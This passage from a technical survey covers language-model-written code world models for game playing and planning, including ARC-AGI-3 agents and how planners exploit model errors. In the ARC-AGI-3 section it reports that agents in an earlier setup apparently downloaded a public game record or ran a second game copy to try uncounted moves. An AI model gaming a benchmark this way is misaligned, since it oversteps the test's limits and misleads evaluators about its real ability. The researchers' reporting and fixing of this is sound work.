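In the other five games, the opponent's cards are hidden, so a planner cannot simulate from the current state. Lehrach and colleagues use a version of MCTS that starts each simulation from a different possible state and pools the results for all the states the player cannot tell apart. Suppose the deck has only a jack, a queen and a king, and the player holds the king. Some simulations give the opponent the jack and others the queen, but the planner has to choose one action for both cases.

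Gemini also writes an inference function, which supplies these possible states. The function takes everything one player has seen and done and returns a complete list of moves by all players, including chance, that could have led to this point. A unit test replays the list in the game program and checks that the player would have seen the same things and made the same moves.

The test checks that a sampled history is possible, but not that the function samples it with the right probability. Leduc poker, one of the five games, uses two jacks, two queens and two kings. Before any shared card appears, a player with a king should expect the opponent to hold the other king one time in five. A function that picks each rank a third of the time would also pass the test. One printed function, for a bargaining game, always assigns the opponent the same private values.

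Training can use an "open deck", where the records show the hidden cards afterwards, or a "closed deck", where they never do. Either way, the agent sees only its own cards when it plays. Open-deck records let the unit tests check every part of the predicted state. With a closed deck, the system can check only whether the sampled history reproduces the player's own observations and whether random play finishes without a crash. Many incorrect versions of the game could pass these tests, so Lehrach and colleagues rely on the written rules and the required functions to steer Gemini away from such versions.

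The closed deck made the inference functions less reliable in new games. The share of tests they passed fell from 100 to 67 per cent in the bargaining game and from 54 to 10 per cent in gin rummy. In Leduc poker, it fell only from 100 to 97 per cent.

### Ten games against Gemini

Lehrach and colleagues then had the planner play 100 matches from each side against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. Both had the rules and the same five records. Four of the games were new, so Gemini could not have seen their code in training. The new games were a larger tic-tac-toe, a small chess variant with invented pieces, a card game called Hand of War, and Quadranto, a chase on a 4 × 4 grid where each player knows only which quarter the other is in.

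These are the results with open-deck training. Each cell gives the figure for moving first, then for moving second.

| Game | Planner's result against Gemini | Games Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 and 0 wins, the rest draws | 0 and 0 |
| Connect Four | 100 and 100 wins | 2 and 1 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (new) | 89 and 93 wins | 0 and 0 |
| Backgammon | 100 and 100 wins | 100 and 100 |
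| Small chess variant (new) | 100 and 100 wins | 92 and 97 |
| Quadranto (new) | 91 and 75 wins | 16 and 0 |
| Hand of War (new) | 35 and 33 wins, 56 and 62 losses | 16 and 0 |
| Bargaining | 8.9 points to 3.3, and 8.8 to 4.7 | 0 and 1 |
| Leduc poker | −0.03 and +1.55 points per game | 0 and 0 |
| Gin rummy | +121 and +123 points per game | 99 and 100 |

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (ICLR 2026) reports that the agent beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games, all except Hand of War. But in backgammon, the chess variant and gin rummy, nearly every win was a forfeit. A player forfeits by failing to give a legal move in time, and the system that ran the matches didn't tell players which moves were legal. These three results show that a program helps an agent follow the rules. Connect Four, the larger tic-tac-toe and the bargaining game are better evidence that it also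 helps the agent play well.

In a stricter comparison, the agent with the learned program played against the same planner using the game's true code. It lost 92 and 93 per cent of its backgammon games, according to Lehrach and colleagues' table, although they write that neither side clearly won in any of the five fully visible games. Backgammon is the only one of the five with dice. Two dice give 21 different rolls, and a planner that treated them all as equally likely would expect doubles 29 per cent of the time instead of 17. This might explain part of the losses, but no experiment tests it.

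In Hand of War, the agent lost 118 games, 50 of them by forfeit because it failed to make a legal move. Surprisingly, it did better after closed-deck training, with 41 wins and 42 losses when moving first and 54 wins and 25 losses when moving second. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that without recorded hidden states to match, Gemini could write a simpler description of the game.

Gin rummy was the real failure, although it counts as one of the nine successes. Gemini used all 500 attempts without passing the tests. The paper's text gives the program's accuracy as 84 per cent in training and 79 per cent on new games, while its table gives 78 and 75. Lehrach and colleagues blame the scoring. A player who ends the round lays down sets and runs one at a time, then the opponent may add cards to them before both count their leftover cards, and special cases earn a bonus. A few recorded games give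 little evidence of these rules, especially since random players seldom collect a hand good enough to end the round. The agent forfeited 94 per cent of its games against the planner with the true code, and it scored slightly worse than a player making random moves.

### Probabilities inside the program

A probabilistic program can make random choices as it runs. Pyro extends Python for writing such programs. In the corridor, the Pyro call `pyro.sample("opens", Bernoulli(0.9))` would return 1 nine times in ten, and the transition function would open the lock when it did. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write world models in Pyro. Their system, POMDP Coder, is named after the partially observable Markov decision process, the formal model of a partially observed environment.

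The language model writes four short programs that describe the possible starting states, the transitions, the observations and the rewards. In one classic test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. The agent should listen until it is confident where the tiger is, then open the other door. The agent tracks what it knows with a set of possible states, called particles. After each action, it runs them through the programs and favours those that fit the new observation.

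POMDP Coder learns from ten human demonstrations, with the hidden states revealed afterwards, as in open-deck training. It scores each program by its coverage:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[P(y_i\mid x_i)>0\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a recorded situation and $y_i$ is what followed. The score is the share of recorded outcomes that the program can produce. The system estimates it by running the program repeatedly and checking whether each outcome appears. To repair the program, the system gives the language model outcomes that never appeared, along with examples of what the program produced instead.

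Coverage does not measure whether the probabilities are right. If a lock opened nine times and jammed once, programs that put its chance of opening at 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 all score 100 per cent. Curtis and colleagues also tried scores that compare the program's distribution with the observed one, but these led to more overfitting and gave the language model less useful feedback. They acknowledge that coverage favours programs that allow too many outcomes, which makes the agent less efficient.

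They tested the system on two classic problems and five small grid worlds in which the agent sees only its surroundings. It matched or beat every alternative, including tables of observed frequencies and a language model that chose each action itself. Learning from both demonstrations and the agent's own attempts mattered. Agents that learned only from demonstrations walked into lava, because no demonstration had shown that lava is deadly, while those that learned only from their own attempts rarely found out that a key opens a door.

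Programs for the starting state were the most prone to memorization. In the world with the locked door, they covered 88 per cent of the training examples on average but only 24 per cent of those held back for testing.

In the robot experiments, a four-legged Spot robot had to find an apple. In a small room, the apple was always on one of three drawer cabinets. In a large lobby with more than twenty pieces of furniture, it was on one of five round tables. From ten demonstrations in each place, POMDP Coder learned which kind of furniture to search, without memorizing the exact spots where the apple had been. Curtis and colleagues report that this made the search more efficient than assuming the apple could be anywhere. With that simpler assumption, the robot still found the apple in all ten runs in the small room and eight of ten in the lobby, so the learned program mostly saved time.

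### Learning without seeing the hidden state

POMDP Coder needs to be shown the hidden states after each episode, which is rarely possible outside a simulator. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pinductor, a system that removes this requirement. Pinductor receives only actions, observations and rewards, along with a task description and a list of the fields that make up a state.

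Pinductor scores a program by how well its particles predict what the agent saw. It runs each particle through the program, compares the predicted observation with the real one, and gives the particle a weight proportional to

$$e^{-d/\kappa}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two observations and $\kappa$ is a fixed tolerance, 0.2 in the grid worlds. A perfect prediction has a weight of 1, a distance of 0.2 reduces it to 0.37, and a distance of 1 to 0.007. A nearly correct program therefore gets partial credit, whereas the closed-deck tests require an exact match. People have to write the distance measure for each type of environment and set the tolerance. The tolerance allows for errors in the program and is not an estimate of how random the environment is.

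When both used the same language model, Pinductor did about as well as POMDP Coder in the grid worlds. Pinductor won 83 per cent of episodes in the lava world, compared with 90 per cent for POMDP Coder. It won 53 per cent in the world with a locked door, where POMDP Coder won 70 per cent, and 80 per cent in the world with four rooms, where POMDP Coder won 60 per cent. Each figure comes from only 30 episodes. In a harder task, a gripper had to stack blocks but could sense only the column in front of it. Pinductor won 60 per cent of those episodes, and POMDP Coder won 100 per cent.

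Six and colleagues traced the failures in the block task by comparing the programs with the true environment on all 423,360 combinations of state and action. In every faulty program, a gripper that tried to move past the end of the row reappeared at the other end, whereas in the real task it stays where it is. No demonstration had shown such a move. Agents with a correct program solved 95 per cent of episodes, while those with the faulty one solved none, because the planner kept trying to use the shortcut. In the lava world, some programs stopped the agent from entering lava, whereas in the real environment entering lava ends the episode. This error did little harm because a planner has no reason to enter lava in either case.

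These experiments barely test how agents model chance. The layout may vary between episodes, and the agent sees only part of it, but each action in the main grid worlds has a fixed result once an episode starts. Even the variants that Six and colleagues call stochastic mostly just add variation in layout. The agent has to work out facts that are already settled, like the position of a goal, rather than how often a lock will jam.

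### Code for the certain part, statistics for the rest

*CASSANDRA* deals with chance during the episode by leaving it out of the code. The system divides the variables into deterministic ones, $s$, and random ones, $x$, and predicts them in that order:

$$p(s_t,x_t\mid \text{past})=p(s_t\mid \text{past})\;p(x_t\mid s_t,\text{past})$$

In a world model of a coffee shop, code calculates the results of fixed rules, such as how much a stock order adds to inventory. A statistical model then uses those results to predict the number of customers. The code is made up of many small functions, and each repair adds, removes or replaces one. The system accepts a repair only if it also improves predictions on separate transitions.

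The statistical model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which. A language model proposes several diagrams from a description of the business, and a search then alters them. The search rewards a close fit to the data, few arrows, and a high probability that the language model answers "yes" when asked whether the diagram is plausible. Small neural networks learn each variable's distribution given the variables it depends on. In the coffee shop, the search found a link that the description didn't mention, from customer satisfaction to the number of customers on the same day. It also added a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk.

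After 50 simulated days, an agent using the full system had an average budget of 9,951. An agent using a version that predicted each random variable independently averaged 4,853, and some of its runs ended in bankruptcy. The two versions had about the same average prediction error, but for planning it mattered more that the model captured how the variables affect each other. This comparison tests only the statistical part of the system, because the planner used the true simulator for the deterministic effects. In a theme park simulation, where the system used its own code for these effects too, 95 per cent of 36 runs avoided bankruptcy for 50 days, compared with 29 per cent for the independent version.

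Someone still has to decide in advance which variables are random. If they listed the corridor's lock as deterministic, the code would have to fit the same contradictory transitions as WorldCoder's. For the theme park, the researchers chose six important random variables to model and used the many others only as inputs.

### Why probabilities are harder to check than rules

A single counterexample disproves a deterministic rule and shows the language model what to repair. But a program that gives a lock a 0.7 chance of opening is consistent with either result of a single attempt, so it takes many attempts to show that the probability is wrong.

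Suppose the lock opens in 14 of 20 tries. That is exactly 70 per cent, but a program with a probability of 0.5 could also produce it. The likelihood ratio compares how probable each program makes this record:

$$\frac{0.7^{14}\times 0.3^{6}}{0.5^{20}}\approx 5.2$$

The record is only about five times as probable under 0.7 as under 0.5. If both programs seemed equally plausible beforehand, there is still about a one in six chance that 0.5 is correct. If the lock kept opening 70 per cent of the time, it would take about 56 tries for the record to become 100 times as probable under 0.7. Distinguishing 0.7 from 0.6 equally well would take more than 200 tries.

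These numbers apply to one probability in one kind of situation. If the chance of a jam depends on the weather or on which key the agent uses, each combination may need its own set of tries. Rare events are even harder to estimate. An event with a 1 per cent chance has more than a one in three chance of never occurring in 100 tries, and if it never occurs, a program that rules it out would have perfect coverage.

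A language model that has learned how dice and cards work can supply their probabilities without any data from the environment, as long as the program can represent probabilities. It would need such data to estimate the probabilities for a particular lock.

### Four ways to write a jamming lock

The methods differ most in what determines the 0.9 chance that the lock opens and in whether one random event can change several things at once.

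| Method | How it represents the lock | Source of the 0.9 | Linked changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rules (PoE-World, OneLife) | A rule that unlocking opens the door, with a lowered weight | Fitted to the record | No |
| Chance player (Lehrach and colleagues) | Two moves by chance, "opens" and "jams" | The game's rules | Yes |
| Probabilistic program (Curtis and colleagues) | A random draw inside the transition function | The language model | Yes |
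| Code with a statistical model (*CASSANDRA*) | A random variable outside the code | Fitted to the record | Yes, where the diagram has an arrow |

A single random event can change two things at once, as when a lock jams and breaks the key. A chance player can represent this as one move and a probabilistic program as one random draw, but weighted rules treat the lock and the key as independent.

A chance player suits board and card games best, because their rules fix the probabilities and the records can show what chance did. The program can also still be tested exactly, which makes it easy to repair. For the lock, where the probability has to come from data, weighted rules and the statistical model have an advantage because an optimizer sets their numbers. A probabilistic program could work the same way if the language model wrote the structure and left an optimizer to set the 0.9. Curtis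 and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, in which statistical inference would bring their overly broad programs closer to the observed frequencies.

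## ARC-AGI-3: general rules against special cases in unknown games

A program can pass a perfect-fit test by storing every recorded transition in a table, like the forty `if` statements for the corridor, but the table can't predict anything the agent hasn't already seen. A program overfits when it stores its examples instead of encoding the rule behind them. Overfitting is harder to notice when most of the program is general and only a few lines are memorized.

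### One red cell

Suppose an agent is playing an unknown game in which the player walks over a grid of coloured cells. On level 1, the player steps onto the cell in column 3, row 5, which is red, and lands back at the start. Here are two programs that explain this:

```python
def step_a(player, move, grid):
    x, y = player[0] + move[0], player[1] + move[1]
    if (x, y) == (3, 5):          # special case: one coordinate
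        return START
    return (x, y)

def step_b(player, move, grid):
    x, y = player[0] + move[0], player[1] + move[1]
    if grid[y][x] == RED:         # rule: any red cell
        return START
    return (x, y)
```

If the player has stepped on no other red cell, both programs reproduce the whole record. On level 2, the red cells are in other places. A planner that uses the first program will send the player across them and avoid column 3, row 5, even if that cell is now ordinary floor.

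The second program could also be wrong. The player may have gone back because the cell was next to a wall, or because ten moves had passed. A single event is consistent with all of these explanations. Choosing the rule about colour assumes that the game's designer wrote rules for kinds of things, which is a reasonable assumption in most games.

### Ways to discourage memorizing

One remedy, as in PatchWorld, is to test the program on held-out transitions. But if these are chosen at random from level 1, they contain the same red cell, and the first program passes. It would fail on a held-out level, but an agent in a new game can only hold out levels it has already reached.

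Another remedy is to prefer short programs. The principle of minimum description length selects the program $M$ that minimizes

$$L(M)+L(D\mid M),$$

where $L(M)$ is the length of the program in bits and $L(D\mid M)$ is the number of bits needed to correct its predictions so that they match the record $D$. On a grid of 64 × 64 cells with 16 colours, naming a cell takes 12 bits and naming a colour takes 4. Once red cells in five places have sent the player back, a list of their coordinates takes 60 bits, and the colour still takes 4. The advantage of the general rule therefore grows with the evidence for it.

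Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a system built on this principle. It contains no neural network and searches for the programs that best compress the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a set of static grid puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each.

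A preference for short programs can also remove a true rule. If a rule takes 40 bits to state but has applied only once, and a correction for that one event takes 20 bits, the shortest description leaves the rule out.

A third remedy is to compare several programs that fit the record about equally well. Pinductor, the system that learns from observations without seeing the hidden state, keeps all the transition functions its language model has written so far. Six and colleagues measure how much these functions disagree about a state $s$ and an action $a$:

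$$\text{VE}(s,a)=-\frac{1}{\log |\mathcal C|}\sum_{y}\frac{V(y)}{|\mathcal C|}\log\frac{V(y)}{|\mathcal C|}$$

Here $\mathcal C$ is the collection of functions and $V(y)$ is the number of them that predict the next state $y$. With four functions, the value is 0 if all agree, 0.41 if one differs from the other three, and 1 if all four differ. Pinductor adds the situations with the most disagreement to its next repair request. The two programs for the red cell would predict different outcomes for all other red cells, so the request would show the language model which cases the record doesn't settle. The measure doesn't identify which program is right. Pinductor also picks its final program at random from those that score within one standard deviation of the best, so that a tiny difference in fit doesn't determine the choice.

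The remaining remedies are to instruct the language model not to write level layouts into the rules, and to prompt it later to replace special cases with shared rules. Rodionov's agents for ARC-AGI-3 use both. Neither requires counting bits, which would be awkward for free-form Python with variable names and comments.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an agent has to explore, work out the goal, model how the game behaves and plan its moves without explicit instructions. At each step it receives a 64 × 64 grid of colour numbers and a list of legal actions. It isn't told what the objects are or what the actions do. Pinductor performed worse as Six and colleagues withheld information about what things in the environment mean, and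 ARC-AGI-3 provides almost none of that information.

Each game has several levels, and later levels usually extend the rules of earlier ones. The games are deterministic, so they don't test how a program handles randomness. A failed attempt ends in "game over". The agent can then reset the level, which counts as an action.

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent uses on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 100 per cent means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as this baseline. Rodionov's published results for single games fit a weighted average in which level $n$ counts $n$ times:

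$$\text{game score}=\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{L} n\,s_n}{\sum_{n=1}^{L} n}$$

$L$ is the number of levels, and $s_n$ is the score for level $n$, with 0 for an unfinished level and 100 for one completed efficiently. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. An agent that completes only the first level scores at most 100/21, or 4.76, and one that completes the first four scores at most 47.62. A program that memorizes level 1 therefore contributes little to the score, most of which depends on rules that still work on later levels.

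Language models often failed at this step. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 records of play by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some agents noticed what an action did in one place but did not infer a correct general rule. Others applied ideas from a familiar game where they didn't fit, or finished an early level without learning anything they could use on the next.

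### An agent that replays its own history

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) presents an agent that writes its understanding of each game in Python. The agent consists of OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a simple script that starts the game and sends fixed prompts. Neither contains any information about particular games. The agent starts with empty templates for three files, which will hold the game's rules, code to convert between game screens and the program's internal state, and a planner.

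After each change, the agent is supposed to run a verifier, which replays all recorded attempts inside the program. In the version that Rodionov describes in most detail, the verifier reconstructs the starting state of an attempt and applies the recorded actions in order. After each action, the program must draw the resulting screen, and all 4,096 cells must match the real screen once any animation has finished. The program must also correctly predict whether the attempt continues, succeeds or fails. OPINE-World, another agent for these games, replays recorded object states instead of screens.

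Replay is stricter than WorldCoder's test, which checks each transition separately, starting from the true state. In a replay, each prediction starts from the program's previous predicted state, so an early mistake carries over into later screens. A program that doesn't track a hidden quantity, such as the number of moves left before the attempt fails, will eventually make a wrong prediction.

A program could replay a recording exactly by memorizing each screen and displaying it at the right step. The instructions for a later version of the agent therefore forbid loading recorded observations into the rules. The function that sets up a level normally receives only the level's number and its first screen, so it has to read the layout from that screen. If the program still needs facts about a particular level, they must go into a separate data structure. If the agent can't explain some visual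 detail, it can patch the affected screen, but the verifier then prints a warning that a rule is probably missing.

The script also repeatedly prompts the agent to simplify its program. A prompt for early levels includes "Assume the real game mechanics are simpler than the current implementation." On later levels, the agent in the July study receives three increasingly broad prompts to simplify the rules, then one to tidy up the planner. If its program had separate cases for red cells at (3, 5) and (2, 7), these prompts should lead it to check what the cells have in common and write one rule about colour. Rodionov calls this a practical substitute for minimum description length, since the agent never calculates any lengths.

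The last part, a plan executor, carries out the planner's sequence of actions in the real game one at a time. After each action, it compares the new screen with the program's prediction and stops at the first difference. Suppose a ten-step plan crosses an unfamiliar red cell on its fourth step. With the first red-cell program, the executor stops after four actions, so the agent does not waste the other six. The executor also provides the held-out test that replay lacks, because the program has to predict each screen before it appears. The agent's instructions told it to use the executor as early as possible, but it could still send actions directly to the game.

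Rodionov ran the agent once on each of the 25 public games. It completed 15 games and averaged 58.12 per cent with GPT-5.5, and completed 8 and averaged 41.29 per cent with GPT-5.4. Seven of GPT-5.5's ten unfinished games ended in technical interruptions, so its average may be too low. Rodionov did not restart the interrupted runs. Runs that go badly take longer and are more likely to be interrupted, so restarts would have replaced mostly bad runs.

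Results for individual games varied widely. GPT-5.5 spent 1,586 actions on the first level of the game dc22 without completing it, while the weaker GPT-5.4 completed four of the game's six levels. One explanation Rodionov offers is that the agent commits to a wrong program too early, then keeps refining it and planning with it. Simplification may not help then, since the shorter program may contain the same false idea. Rodionov suggests having the agent track competing explanations and choose actions that would tell them apart.

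An agent can also avoid learning the rules by finding the answers elsewhere. In an earlier version of the test setup, one agent appears to have downloaded a public record of the game it was playing. Another apparently started a second copy of its game, where it could try moves that weren't counted. Rodionov discarded the results from that setup, removed the names of the game and the benchmark from everything the agent could read, and blocked web access and second copies. Simpler versions of the agent, with fewer instructions, had been more likely to use such shortcuts.

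### Four variants on 25 games

The May agent combined several mechanisms, and its results could not show which of them helped. Rodionov separated them in July in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, which compares four variants:

| Variant | What the agent has to maintain | Simplification prompts | Replay verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual | A description of the game in words | No | No |
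| Executable | The description, a program and a planner | No | No |
| Simplification | The same | Yes | No |
| Verification | The same, in files with a fixed structure | Yes | Yes |

All four variants could run Python. The textual agent could write a short script to search for a route or count objects, but did not have to maintain a simulator of the game. The study therefore tests the value of a lasting, executable world model and provides little evidence about whether agents need code at all.

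The comparison did not include the plan executor. It remained in the verification variant's files, but no prompt mentioned it. The script also did not require the agent to run the verifiers or to plan with the program it had written.

Each variant played all 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each at the effort settings "high" and "xhigh", which control how long the model reasons. There was one run per combination, 400 in total. Every run began with a new agent and an empty workspace, and stopped if the agent used 1,500 actions on one level. If a run failed for technical reasons and could not resume, Rodionov repeated all 25 games with the same variant, model and effort setting. This happened once.

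The table gives the average score, with the number of uncompleted levels out of 183 in brackets.

| Language model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (85) | 33.54 (92) | 30.60 (88) | 39.16 (78) |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 (71) | 44.72 (73) | 53.10 (59) | 53.72 (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (36) | 51.16 (53) | 58.35 (34) | 65.64 (22) |
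| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 (17) | 69.70 (17) | 73.09 (14) | 74.78 (12) |

The verification variant ranked first in all four settings, leading the simplification variant by as little as 0.62 points and as much as 8.56. If the four variants were equally good, a given variant would rank first in every setting in only one of 256 such studies, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the ranking.

The evidence for the other mechanisms is weaker. Requiring a program without verification lowered the score in three of four settings, by up to 7.69 points with GPT-5.5 at high effort. Adding simplification then raised the score in three of four, by between 3.39 and 8.38 points. By chance alone, at least three of four settings would move in a given direction about 31 per cent of the time. Simplification lowered the score in the weakest setting, GPT-5.4 at high effort. Rodionov had expected that repeated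 rewriting might damage a program if the agent writing it did not yet understand the game.

A single bad run can also noticeably change an average. In one game, the verification variant with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort completed only the first level and scored 4.76, while the textual variant scored 90.56 and the simplification variant 100. If the verification variant had scored 100, its average over the 25 games would have risen by 3.8 points, more than twice its lead over the simplification variant in that setting. One run per game is too few to tell how often such failures happen.

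The verification variant's advantage may not come from replay alone. Besides the verifiers, this variant received templates, a fixed division of the program into parts, and tools for inspecting mismatches, any of which could have helped. No variant had verification without simplification, so the advantage could also come from combining the two. A fair test of replay would give two agents the same templates and tools and let only one run the verifier.

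Verification also cost between 1.8 and 3.3 times as much as the textual variant, measured in tokens weighted by price. For both language models, spending the money on more reasoning worked better. The textual variant with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort scored 72.51, compared with 65.64 for verification at high effort, and cost a third as much. The language model and its effort setting made a larger difference than the choice of variant. The average across the four variants rose from 34.36 in the weakest setting to 72.52 in the strongest, while the gap between the best and worst variants in any one setting was never more than 14.48.

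### GPT-5.6 Sol completes every public level

Rodionov then tested the textual and verification variants with a newer language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both received a faster game client and an extra prompt to make agents that keep failing on a level look for evidence they have missed, form a new explanation and state a different plan. Without this prompt, an agent with a wrong program might persist for a long time. In runs that Rodionov discarded after a computer restarted, one agent had taken 1,008 actions on a level that people complete in 61.

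| Variant and effort | Score | Uncompleted levels | Actions | Cost in millions of weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual, xhigh | 92.34 | 5 | not reported | 32.32 |
| Verification, xhigh | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 90.75 |
| Textual, max | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 30.60 |
| Verification, max | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103.49 |

At maximum effort, the textual agent completed every level with 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baselines, which total 17,135. So it did not need a lasting program, simplification prompts or replay to solve these games. Agents that used verification still scored higher, and they completed every level even at the lower effort setting. But at maximum effort, verification raised the score by only 2.8 points and cost more than three times as much.

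The agents used far fewer actions than people in total but still scored below 100, because a fast level doesn't make up for a slow one in another game. With scores this close to the limit, the 0.2-point difference between the two verification runs means little.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both came out after the public games, so their training data may have included solutions. Hiding the names makes it harder to recall a solution, but a language model could still recognize a game from its screens. Memorized solutions are less likely to be the main explanation, however, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.33 per cent on the same public games in ARC Prize's own evaluation, according to Zeng and colleagues. Memorization should have raised that score too. This argument isn't conclusive, because the software around a language model can affect how well it uses what it learned in training.

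Zeng and colleagues' own system, Schema, also builds a code world model of each game. They report scores of about 99 per cent on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not fully comparable to Rodionov's because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or more effort, and kept the better result. A rerun could therefore raise a game's score but not lower it, even if the stronger model or extra effort made no difference on average.

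### Scores on games outside the public set

The creators of ARC-AGI-3 chose the 25 public games as an easier demonstration set. They reserve two other sets, semi-private and private, to test whether an agent can handle games it has never seen. Rodionov had no access to these sets. Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51 per cent in March to 7.78 per cent in July, with GPT-5.6 Sol achieving the July score.

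Part of the reason was the harness, the software that passes screens and actions between the game and the language model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described changing the harness to keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next and to condense the conversation when it grew too long. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. An agent that loses its reasoning after every move has to rediscover the rules unless it has written them down.

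In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model choose which notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9 per cent with the other, called a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, as in OpenAI's experiment. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

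The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. Astra needed the harness to reach 99.9 per cent, but GPT-5.6, an earlier model, did not come close with similar support. The same two settings only tripled its scores, which would raise 13.33 per cent to just 40.

GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 per cent in November, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores as of early December, without naming the set of games:

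| Language model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

None of these results compares a code world model with an alternative. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning. This is closer to the description in Rodionov's textual variant than to a Python simulator with a verifier. Replay cannot raise the score of a model that already scores 100 per cent, so testing whether it helps would require harder games, weaker models or the standard harness.

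Agents in the separate Kaggle competition run offline on limited hardware and generally use weaker models. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56 per cent. According to ARC Prize, the team's entry for an earlier prize in June was a small open model that played by writing and running Python.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entrant, an agent that tests its ideas about a game with short batches of actions. Much as Rodionov had proposed, it keeps a record of rejected explanations, along with confirmed rules and reusable scripts. It saves these in files, which remain available when the language model's context is full and the model has to start afresh. The agent scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices, so the score doesn't show how much the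 files contributed.

The winning entry in the contest's paper track, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, keeps the whole history of what the agent saw and did and lets the language model search it with code. Like the table at the start of this section, this history predicts nothing about new situations by itself, so the language model has to infer the general rule from it.

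## A model that passes its test and loses: rare rules and planners

Even a program made of general rules is usually wrong somewhere. An error does more harm the more often the planner's choices depend on it. Because the planner compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, it favours plans that the program overrates.

Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the program independently overrates or underrates each by one point, with equal probability. A plan picked at random has a 1 in 2 chance of being overrated, but the plan with the highest predicted score is overrated unless the program underrates all ten, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to choose one because the program overrated it.

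### False opportunities and omitted dangers

The faulty corridor program let the agent walk through a locked door. This is a false opportunity, a benefit that the program predicts but the environment doesn't provide. A search for the shortest route finds it at once. Suppose instead that the program models the door correctly but leaves out a trapdoor in cell 2. This omitted danger doesn't draw the planner toward it, and the agent falls in only because its route happens to cross that cell.

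Both errors make the program too optimistic. An error that makes it too pessimistic, such as treating the door as a permanent wall, keeps the planner away from the door, so the agent may never discover the mistake. WorldCoder therefore requires its programs to be optimistic.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how strongly false opportunities in neural world models attract planners. In one task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, shifts its next samples towards the best 30, and repeats. Tian, Wen and Li carried out the current plan after every round. The plan solved 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, but only 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. Over the same rounds, the model predicted that the plans were getting closer and closer to the goal.

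In seven of the 13 tested combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent. No score calculated from the model's own predictions reliably separated the failing plans from the good ones, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the model.

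*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one way of acting above another when their order is reversed in the real environment. The paper proves that when the agent can choose among all possible mixtures of actions, a model is exploitable unless its ranking matches the environment's exactly or it rates everything the same. So a model that distinguishes some options but misses real differences between others must also rank some pair backwards.

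The reversal may be tiny, so the paper also limits its size. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on wrong next states for any one state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$, no reversal is larger than $\varepsilon$ if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}<\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ the left side is 10, which rules out reversals larger than $100\,\delta$. But a deterministic program that gets a single transition wrong has a $\delta$ of 1, because it puts all its probability on the wrong state. The paper's exact limit then allows a reversal as large as all the reward available after the first step. Under this theorem, high average accuracy therefore doesn't protect a code world model from large reversals, which depend on where its errors are.

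### A tiebreak that random games rarely reach

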